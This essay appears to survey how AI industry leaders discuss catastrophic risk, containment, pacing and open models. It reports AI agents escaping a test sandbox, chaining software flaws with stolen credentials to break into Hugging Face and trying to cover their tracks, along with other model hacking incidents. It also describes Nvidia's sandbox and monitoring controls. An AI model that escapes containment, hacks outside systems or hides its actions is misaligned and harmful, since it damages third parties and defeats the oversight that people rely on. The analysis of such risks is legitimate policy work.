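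Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification (checking that a chip does what its designers intended) and 20 per cent into design. He thinks most AI labs put 80 per cent into making models more capable, and he expects that balance to flip.

How much this would slow the labs depends on how they do it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 for capability and 20 for evaluation. If it swaps the two figures, its work on capability falls by three quarters, probably a bigger slowdown than Amodei wants. If it keeps capability at 80 and raises evaluation tenfold, to 200, evaluation makes up about 71 per cent of the total and capability work doesn't slow down, but the lab needs almost three times as many chips. Huang presumably has the second version in mind, since he said that the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

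This argument is strong for the systems that companies sell today. It gives a lab plenty to do without requiring agreement on the probability of doom. People made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and testing parts, without first settling how dangerous flying might become in theory.

### Klein on labs whose rivals won't wait

Klein raised a difficulty with "don't ship". He pointed to a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. A lab that is unsure whether its system is safe may know that its rivals won't wait while it finds out. If it waits, it will lose customers, and this might not make anyone safer, because a rival could release something similar a month later.

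Huang rejected the premise. "These are companies with agency," he said. If he believed he was about to launch an unsafe product, he said, he would be entirely free not to launch it. He couldn't accept that the whole American public was pushing the labs to release untested products. He found it strange that chief executives wanted exemptions from competition and product liability law before they slowed down, and said this was new to him.

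Huang is right about blame. A restaurant that serves bad chicken because the place next door is cheaper is still responsible for the chicken. But the employees were describing what companies under pressure are likely to do, and they hadn't blamed the American public for it. Huang deflected their question about competition, because reminding each company that it is free to stop doesn't change what happens to the one that stops.

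His answer also begins with "if I believe", but a lab that wrongly believes its product is safe will still release it. OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was secure in July.

He was more direct about labs that know they have lost control. If they say they cannot contain their experiments and that a model will get out and damage the world, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. Few of the executives who warn about AI have been as blunt, and Amodei's own promise to stop covers only Anthropic.

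Neither man, however, addresses containment that works most of the time, which is what the record so far suggests labs have. No lab has announced that containment is impossible, and none is likely to. Tom's Hardware reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system, and that Google confirmed its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year. Huang doesn't say how many such cases would mean a lab has to close.

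It is also unclear who would close an unsafe lab. Klein pushed back on trusting the labs to police themselves, and Huang's support for outside auditors partly answers that objection. An auditor can report that a lab is unsafe, but somebody else has to act. Liability law mostly helps people who have already suffered harm. To shut a lab before an accident, a government would probably need powers much like those Amodei wants to give it, but Huang had told CBS five days earlier that new rules were unnecessary.

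Nvidia could do some of this itself. Wallstreetcn reports that Huang ruled out supplying computing power to systems that people take no part in evaluating. Enforcing that would be a costly signal, because Nvidia would have to inspect how its customers test their models and refuse some sales.

### Accidents before anything ships

OpenAI was still testing its agents, before any release, when they broke into Hugging Face. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, they were trying to complete a benchmark called ExploitGym inside a restricted environment for cybersecurity tests. They escaped, combined several software flaws with stolen credentials and reached the systems that Hugging Face runs for its users. At the King's meeting, Huang had blamed AI's security problems on "products that had not been ready for release", but that doesn't explain the best-known case, which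 happened before release. Delaying the product to test it for longer would have meant more of the same kind of testing that led to the accident.

Huang's better reply is that a lab should not run a model it can't contain, whether or not it ever means to sell it. This is a good rule, and OpenAI followed a version of it in late September, when it paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools, so that it could close gaps in its network restrictions. But the rule goes well beyond "don't ship" because it covers a model's development as well as its sale, which is also the first principle in Amodei's outline for a law. It contradicts Huang's distinction between regulating products and leaving the technology alone, because a model in a test environment isn't yet a product.

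Liability has a different weakness because it applies only after the damage is done. Defenders of Huang's view can fairly answer that a company takes more care to avoid an accident if it expects to pay for one. That works well for accidents of ordinary size, but less well when the damage is greater than the company is worth, because a company can't pay more than it has, and the disaster itself would reduce its value. It doesn't work at all for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. The same laws on unauthorised entry were in force in July and didn't prevent the break-in that month, though they may have prevented others that nobody heard about.

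The comparison with chipmaking raises a deeper problem. Before engineers verify a chip, someone writes a specification of what it should do. If it should add two numbers, they can check that it does, and for parts of the design they can prove that it always will. Eighty per cent of Nvidia's effort achieves a lot because the company has that specification.

Nobody has a specification for good behaviour. Huang describes alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits, which assumes that the developer can list them. An office manager who asks an assistant to get a refund from a supplier doesn't add that forging a lawyer's letter is forbidden, because she relies on the assistant to know. An AI agent may not know, or may know and do it anyway, and a longer list only covers what somebody thought to include. Labs could devote 80 per cent of their effort to verification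 without having written down what they were verifying.

Containment is different because people can specify it exactly. They can permit an agent to open one set of files and no others, and engineers can check whether the barrier holds. Huang's argument is therefore strongest when applied to containment and weakest when applied to the other fault he found in the July break-in.

### A fence for AI agents

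On 28 September, Nvidia introduced a product based on the stronger half of the argument, that safety is engineering. The Open Agent Safety Platform has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry, and its controls sit outside the model, so the model can't override them.

OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off space on a computer. Nvidia says it denies access by default and grants only the permissions the agent's task requires. The customer decides which files, networks, tools and passwords an agent may use. A separate program, the supervisor, inspects every request the agent sends out, so a customer can let an agent read from an outside service but not write to it. The limits still apply if the agent starts other agents. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the supervisor also uses formal logic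 to verify the permissions a customer has granted. Chip designers do something similar, and it's possible here because permissions can be written down.

Sentry is there in case the sandbox fails. It monitors the agents from a separate processor that they can't reach. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary. OpenShell also works on other companies' hardware, but for now Sentry works only on Nvidia's own servers.

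ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* quotes Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, saying that "from what we know" the company's platform could have stopped the breach if frontier labs had been using it early on to evaluate models. This is plausible, because the agents got out through the kind of gaps that OpenShell is meant to close. But OpenAI's agents were already in a restricted environment and combined several flaws to leave it, and OpenShell may have flaws too. Nvidia could make the claim more convincing by running similar agents on the same benchmark inside the sandbox and publishing the results. Boitano also implicitly concedes that the agents needed to be stopped in the laboratory, well before any product was ready to ship.

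More than 100 organisations backed the launch, including Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's support shows that people who disagree about the risk of extinction can want the same safeguards. OpenAI, Google, Meta, AMD and Intel weren't on the list. HotHardware attributes this to their competition with Nvidia in AI chips, rather than to a belief that agent security is unimportant. We therefore can't infer from their absence how the heads of AMD and Intel would answer a question about catastrophe.

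OpenShell leaves two problems unsolved. An agent with permission to send email can send a lie, and no rule about files or networks will catch it. The customer also sets the limits, so if the customer wants to attack somebody, OpenShell will enforce limits that allow the attack.

### Patel on selling chips to China

Patel's April interview was about customers of that kind. He began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced but was holding back because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser and one that was 27 years old. Patel asked whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train a model like that and run millions of copies.

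Huang didn't answer yes or no. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" and that China already had plenty of it. He also said that China made at least 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and had half the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and for both countries to agree on what not to use AI for. He added that finding bugs was what AI was supposed to do.

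In his follow-up, Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States because export controls kept the best chipmaking machines out of China. He argued that this gap had let an American company reach Mythos's abilities first and give others time to repair their software. He said the amount of computing power also mattered because a million copies of a hacking model are more dangerous than a thousand.

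Huang did answer the question here. He said China has so much spare energy that it can get the same result by connecting more of its older chips. If he's right, withholding Nvidia's chips gains America little time. But he also said that Chinese companies buy from Nvidia "because our chips are better". Patel asked why the Chinese would want the chips so much if they could manage just as well without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei sells so many chips in China, but not why Chinese labs would lose nothing by using them.

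Patel then drew an analogy with enriched uranium, which can also do good or harm and which America doesn't export to its rivals. Huang called it "a lousy analogy", since the Chinese can make chips themselves. But Huang conceded that it would be "not good" if Chinese companies reached the next Mythos first and found the flaws in American software, and when Patel asked how running Chinese models on American technology would prevent attacks, he replied, "There's no guarantee either way."

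Huang wouldn't grant that the sales might add to the danger. Patel said that any extra computing power helps China train better models. Huang wanted him to acknowledge instead that any extra sales help the American technology industry. Near the end, Patel asked him to set the benefits aside and say whether a stronger Chinese hacking capability was a potential downside. Huang instead named a downside of not selling, which was that America would give up the world's second-largest market and future AI models would run best on Chinese chips. He came closest to conceding the point when he said in passing, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

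Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, judged that Huang "evaded time and again", and noted that he has to keep the American government, the Chinese leadership, his employees and his shareholders content at the same time. The verdict is a little harsh, because Huang argued at length about how much the chips matter. But he could have said that selling them carries some risk and that the benefits are larger, which is a respectable position. Engineers designing a bridge discuss how it might fall down, so Huang abandoned the engineering method he recommends to everyone else when he declined to name the risk.

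Mowshowitz may have found the reason in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Mowshowitz, who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, saw no hint in the first half of the interview that Huang thinks he is running anything but an ordinary computer hardware business. Patel's questions would sound strange to someone who thinks that. Huang told Patel that he "might as well say it to electricity".

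Few other interviewers have tested Huang on this. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* counted more than fifteen podcasts of at least an hour that he had done since the export controls began in October 2022, and found that almost none had really raised chips or China.

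## The case for human control, wide access and open models

Many executives take positions between Amodei's push for a slowdown and Huang's flat dismissal of catastrophe. Most run large platform companies, publish open models or invest in technology. They worry about whether people will keep power over AI and how many people will share it.

### Microsoft puts control before capability

In February 2023 an interviewer asked Satya Nadella about AI going wrong in a way that is "lights out for humanity", according to a transcript that a reader posted under Obsolete's essay. He replied that runaway AI would be a real problem, that the way to deal with it was to prevent it, and that people should start with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he told WIRED he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

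On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Nadella endorsed outside audits and said the industry needed ways to make pacing "more than just talk", The Indian Express reports. His conditions were that the benefits of AI spread widely, that open and closed models both thrive, and that no handful of entities control the frontier. He also wanted every company to keep control of its own knowledge without depending on any one model provider.

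Nadella has also advised companies to treat AI models as insider risks. Security teams use that term for employees and contractors, who can do great damage because they already have passwords and permissions. Companies can follow this advice without believing that a model has bad intentions, because careless insiders are dangerous too.

The day after Nadella's post, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* says the company had worked on it for five to six months, so it wasn't a hurried answer to Amodei. Under the draft, a Microsoft model would have to:

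- accept interruption, correction and shutdown;
- set no goals of its own and stay within the task that somebody authorised;
- act and reason in ways that human auditors can follow;
- fail a task if finishing it would break a rule;
- never claim to be conscious or to have feelings or rights.

Some prohibitions are absolute, including those on helping with weapons capable of mass harm and on large-scale manipulation. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model) come next, followed by the individual user's preferences.

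The rule about failing is the most relevant to the summer's events, since agents that obeyed it would have given up on their benchmark and left Hugging Face alone. But Microsoft doesn't claim that its models will reliably obey it. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company isn't using the draft in training yet. It plans to revise the draft after a six-week consultation, then use it to guide development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and admits that written objectives can't ensure alignment, because models may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

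The code is perhaps best read as a first attempt at the specification that Huang's engineering approach needs. Microsoft seems to know how rough it is, since it asked the public, "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?"

Microsoft claims more than it can support when it states flatly in the draft that its models are not conscious, because it also told the public that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled". It has a better, practical reason for the rule, which is that it thinks training models to imitate consciousness makes them harder to contain and control. That could be true whether or not the models are conscious.

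Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, had already explained the thinking behind the code in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He describes very advanced systems that work on particular problems within limits, and rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Microsoft says it would give up some capability or autonomy to keep humans in control. If customers preferred agents that finish the job by any means, doing so could lose Microsoft business and would show that it was serious, but writing a draft sacrifices little. Suleyman called the July break-in "a warning shot" and said the labs should now coordinate to keep control of the technology. Asked about pacing, he said only that it was a good time for everybody to have the conversation and "take a breath".

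Keeping humans in control leaves open the question of which humans should have it. A model that never resists correction will do what its operator wants unless an absolute prohibition forbids it, so its behavior depends a great deal on who the operator is.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has played down the danger for a decade, though his reasons have changed. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing Meta or its rivals would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risks.

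That year he also told Dwarkesh Patel that worries about bioweapons made sense, but that he lay awake worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI". The Future of Life Institute, which collected these remarks, notes that he placed deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks". Deception was no longer theoretical two years later, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes tried to cover their tracks.

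In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." and said that before worrying about superintelligence, people needed at least a "hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He has since left Meta to found his own company, AMI Labs. His argument depends on superintelligence being far away, but his former boss now expects people to be using it in the next few years. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, even though they may have been less intelligent than a cat by LeCun's standards.

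In a July 2026 interview, Zuckerberg said that optimism "should empirically be the default assumption". As evidence he cited historical precedent, recent jobs data and his own use of AI for parenting and fitness, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*. These are decent reasons to expect AI to be useful, but they have little bearing on the risk of rare disasters.

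Mark Zuckerberg published his full argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The timing was awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what is good, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He had made the same point in July, when he said it was "literally impossible to have a single benevolent superintelligence" aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). He concludes that safety has to come from many AI agents with different owners and goals, which would check one another as competing interests do in a democracy or a market.

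If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about hacking: one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

Zuckerberg therefore thinks the most dangerous scenario is a leading lab training powerful models and keeping them for itself, however responsible its reasons sound. Anthropic saw its decision in April to hold back Claude Mythos Preview as a precaution, but Zuckerberg's view would be an argument against it.

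He applies the argument to himself up to a point. He writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. But he controls Meta, so if directors displeased him, he might soon remove them.

### Would the balance hold?

The courtroom example works because a trial is an even contest with a judge. Hacking is less even because a defender has to close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. Zuckerberg may be right that defenders win eventually, once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he proposes that labs share unfinished models with the government so that it can protect critical systems early. This is sensible, but it gives the government access before the public. He also expects the police and the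 military to have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models, so his balance of power requires a good deal of deliberately unequal access to AI.

The argument is even harder to make for biology. Access to a superintelligent AI biologist doesn't protect people from a pathogen someone else has made until somebody has made, tested and distributed a vaccine. Zuckerberg asks for humility because there are few precedents, and notes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He would restrict dangerous materials, speed up new treatments and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for such examples is reasonable for harms that start small, but it is a poor plan for pandemics because the first example could be one.

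Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. This is slightly unfair, because he does discuss losing control. But his remedy is again to distribute the agents widely, and recursive self-improvement is a problem for his argument.

Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If such a system ran on 5 per cent of the world's computing power, it would do more than five times as much work as everyone else would with the other 95 per cent. He sees this danger and suggests two ways to avoid it. Several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, or companies could reserve "the significant majority" of computing power for people's own goals.

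In the example, though, people already have 95 per cent of the computing power and it doesn't save them. It would if the system shared its inventions, making everyone's computers 100 times as productive. But then somebody would have to be able to make the system share them, and the balance of power was supposed to make that kind of control unnecessary.

His other reason for confidence is that billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust. If billions do adopt them, he reasons, somebody must have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests. Wide adoption shows that people trust a product, but it is much weaker evidence that they should. More than a billion people smoke, for example, even though smoking harms them.

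### Zuckerberg on slowing down

In mid-September Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at whatever pace safety requires. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and added that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". But he supported outside evaluators and wanted more of them, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

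The delay is better evidence than the post, if safety was really the reason for it. He is right that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, but that incentive protects only the people giving the instructions, so an agent could still help a burglar rob someone else.

Mint points out that limits on the speed of development could lock in the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI have over Meta. This is a serious form of the worry about concentration, but whether it applies depends on the kind of limit. Capping how fast every lab may improve its models would preserve the current order, whereas if the limit applied only to models above a certain level of capability, the companies behind could catch up while the leaders waited.

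In an October interview with the Financial Times, summarised by the Jordanian news site Khaberni, Zuckerberg said he was much closer to seeing AI as a technology that people can engineer with ordinary safeguards than as something like a conscious person, which is also Huang's position. Khaberni also reports that Meta plans to keep its newest Muse model closed and to offer the strongest versions only to businesses. In August, Zuckerberg had promised some open models "soon" and warned that labs building for companies would shift power towards institutions.

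### Open models and the problem of recall

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. If a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download, run, study and change the model. Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, hosts many such open models. In early November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Delangue put his P(doom) at close to zero and said the real danger was a few companies developing frontier models in secret. Four months earlier, a lab's secret model had broken into Hugging Face. Nvidia, which Huang runs, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion.

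The strongest argument for open models is about power. If only one company had the best AI, it could decide what everyone else may use it for, raise its prices or serve one government against the rest. People who worry about losing control of AI can agree with this, and Amodei listed a company seizing power among the dangers in his January essay. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the labs that wanted to coordinate of being "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks wrote that demanding a preferred set of rules as a condition of not building superintelligence "will look like blackmail". The blackmail charge fits OpenAI poorly, since Altman wrote on 13 September that his company needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting on safety work.

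The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, made this argument and dismissed fears of doom in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He called it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is code that people build, own and control. That reasoning assumes people will stay in control, which is the point in dispute.

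Open models also let more people look for faults. An outside researcher with the weights can run any test she likes and examine the model's insides without needing its maker's permission or relying on its maker's report. Delangue argued in September that safety wouldn't "be solved behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs", and Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators. Zuckerberg says that open-source software has proved more secure because many people find its flaws, and that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch its systems after the attack.

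The comparison with software is only partly right. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, so outsiders mostly find a model's faults by testing it. Fixes also work differently. When software developers issue a fix, users install it because they want to be safe. If researchers discover that an open model can help people make a pathogen, its developer can publish a safer version, but the people who want the pathogen will keep the old one.

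The main objection to open models is that a company can't control how they are used after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things for the copies other people hold, and they can train the safeguards away. The company therefore has to be right at release about everything the model might do, including with tools that nobody has invented yet. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harmful examples emerge doesn't work for open weights, because the company can't recall them.

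Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model. He is right if open models ever become capable of causing a catastrophe, because anyone could avoid the law by publishing their models openly. It doesn't follow that governments should restrict the open models people use now. A company could also give defenders months to use a model before publishing it, which would slow its release but keep many of the benefits of openness.

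Defenders of openness can answer that concentrated power may be as hard to undo as the release of a model's weights. A government that has used AI to secure itself against its citizens won't give up the AI because they ask. Either mistake could be permanent, so the disagreement is largely about which is more likely, and neither side has good evidence on that. But for a model that could help one person kill millions, the case for withholding the weights seems stronger, because no one can retrieve them once they are published, whereas competition and outside inspection can limit a company's power.

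### Executives who say less

Sundar Pichai answers questions about extreme risk less often than his colleagues at Google DeepMind do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he gave no figure for his P(doom). He said the underlying risk was pretty high, but he was optimistic because the more likely a catastrophe looked, the more humanity would unite to prevent it. This assumes that people will recognise the danger in time and agree on what it is, which the heads of the AI companies haven't yet done. At the Paris AI summit a few months earlier, he had said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He may have meant the risk to countries that adopt AI late, but countries can recover from adopting it late.

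Amazon's leaders have been more optimistic. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped. In December 2023 he said AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them, though that could still be true if the risk were large. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, praised the benefits of AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders and didn't mention extinction. When Good Morning America asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

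An executive's silence is harder to interpret in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, but Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is almost no evidence of what he believes. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference in 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he was talking about AI taking over all human work. Alibaba's leaders seldom discuss extreme risks.

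The exception is Z.ai, another Chinese company that publishes open models. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, have acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks. In October 2025 Zhang signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Amodei rejects a ban and has never called for anything as strict.

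## How answers change with the setting and the year

Satya Nadella called runaway AI a real problem in February 2023 but was not worried about AGI four months later. He may have changed his mind, but the questions also differed. The second interviewer asked him whether the industry was on a path to superintelligence.

The dates of an executive's answers help to tell a change of mind from a change of audience. Executives who change their minds should start answering differently everywhere at about the same time, while those who adapt their answers to their listeners may tell a senator one thing and an investor another in the same month. Sam Altman and Elon Musk are the best test cases because both have talked about AI and extinction for more than ten years, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of their private messages to each other public.

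### Five kinds of answer

Most of the answers on record are of five kinds:

- The executive gives a number. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, reports Musk's estimate from February 2025 of a 20 per cent chance of human "annihilation".
- The executive declines to give one. Lila Ibrahim would say only that the chance was "not zero", and Royle quotes her putting this down to "the engineer in me".
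- The executive turns to a nearer risk. When a senator reminded Altman in 2023 that he had once called AI a threat to humanity's existence, Altman talked about jobs.
- The executive turns to the benefits or to China. Nadella answered the question about superintelligence by saying he was "much more focused on the benefits to all of us".
- The executive attacks somebody's motives. Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's mission, and Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI for the sake of his own AI company, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026).

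When an executive changes the subject, listeners learn almost nothing about what the executive believes. A chief executive who privately puts the risk at 30 per cent and one who puts it at zero could both talk about jobs. An attack on a critic's motives can be accurate, such as pointing out that Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, and still leave open how dangerous AI is.

### Sam Altman

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had no AI company. In June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime, as Obsolete reports.

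Between those two remarks, he wrote privately to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November he proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the company released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

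What Altman wrote in private in 2015 therefore matched what he published, which is decent evidence that he meant it. But he may have tailored his private messages to Musk, a very rich man who was known to fear AI and whose help he wanted. The blog post is better evidence in this respect, because Altman published it three months before he raised the project with Musk.

#### Two Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. ChatGPT had been out for less than six months, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the senators were considering whether to regulate the industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's line about the greatest threat, suggested that he might have meant jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

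Altman answered about jobs, accepting a much milder reading of his blog post, which had been about the survival of humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic testifying beside him, told the senators that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't told them what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He didn't mention the risk of extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

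Sam Altman is unlikely to have changed his mind about extinction risk in two weeks, so the setting probably explains most of the difference. Senator Blumenthal had also made the question easy to avoid, and most witnesses would have avoided it. Marcus's intervention suggests that reporters could learn more by asking the same question twice.

At that hearing Altman also asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. This time the setting was much the same, so it can't explain the change, but the politics were different. Donald Trump had returned to office promising less regulation, and in January Altman had stood beside him at the White House to announce a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion. Altman could also have come to believe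 that licensing was a bad idea. We can't infer from his view of a licensing law how likely he thought extinction was.

#### The softer years

His tone on extinction had softened before then. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can sincerely say that and also sign the statement, as he had six months earlier. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, doesn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specifies is disruption in the labour market. He published it shortly before OpenAI closed a funding round that valued it at $157 billion.

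Obsolete argues that as the AI companies grew, their founders came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but acknowledges that their views may have changed with the technology. The dates fit both explanations. ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, which could have reassured Altman, but over the same period OpenAI also had many more people to satisfy. Private messages from 2024 might show which explanation is right, but the best-known messages from the lawsuit are years older.

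#### Altman in 2026

By 2026 Altman sounded worried again. In April, after two attacks on his home in one week, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", Axios reports. In late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society time to catch up, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). He had therefore already raised the idea when he wrote on 12 September that he agreed with Dario Amodei, the CEO of rival Anthropic, "that we need to pace the frontier". He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

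Altman then repeated this to other audiences. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that on 23 September he and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, and warned that it could outpace people's ability to control it. On 22 November he shared an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted common limits that companies could pass only once they understood how their models behave. In a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), Altman hoped that the field could agree to such limits.

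Altman's answers are hard to explain by business pressure alone. OpenAI was worth far more in 2026 than in 2024 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so business pressure should have made him even more reassuring. He also contradicted President Trump, who called the alarm a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. On 17 September, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended pacing since Trump's attack, but Altman did so within a week of that complaint.

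But after the break-in, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so a cheerful answer from Altman would have sounded ignorant or dishonest. The July events probably both frightened him and made frightened talk safer for his reputation.

His September announcement that safety work would keep OpenAI from going public in 2026 may not help tell these apart. OpenAI's chief financial officer had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call for* reports. If that was already the earliest likely date, he gave up very little by ruling out 2026.

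### Elon Musk

Musk's warnings have changed less. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Mark Zuckerberg invited him to their first meeting that year to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Obsolete takes the story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Zuckerberg may well have believed his own reassurances, but concern about lawmakers evidently influenced how he wanted people to discuss the danger.

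In his early emails, Musk seems to have feared the people who might control AI at least as much as the technology. In February 2016 he wrote to a colleague at OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

That helps explain why Musk has twice responded to an AI company that alarmed him by starting another one. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that the idea took shape after an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". According to Obsolete, several independent sources attribute similar private remarks to Page, who reportedly regards superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution.

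In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that it hurt when he attacked OpenAI in public. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). Musk incorporated xAI the following month, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which he signed. He might have thought a pause was best and his own lab second best, but a pause would also have suited him because xAI had no work to halt yet.

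#### Twenty per cent and the end of money

Musk gave his 20 per cent estimate on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, the same month he and several investors tried to buy OpenAI. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026) puts their bid at $97.4 billion. In April 2026 he told a jury that AI "could make us more prosperous, but it could also kill us all". By August he had told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", because AI and robots would make goods so cheap.

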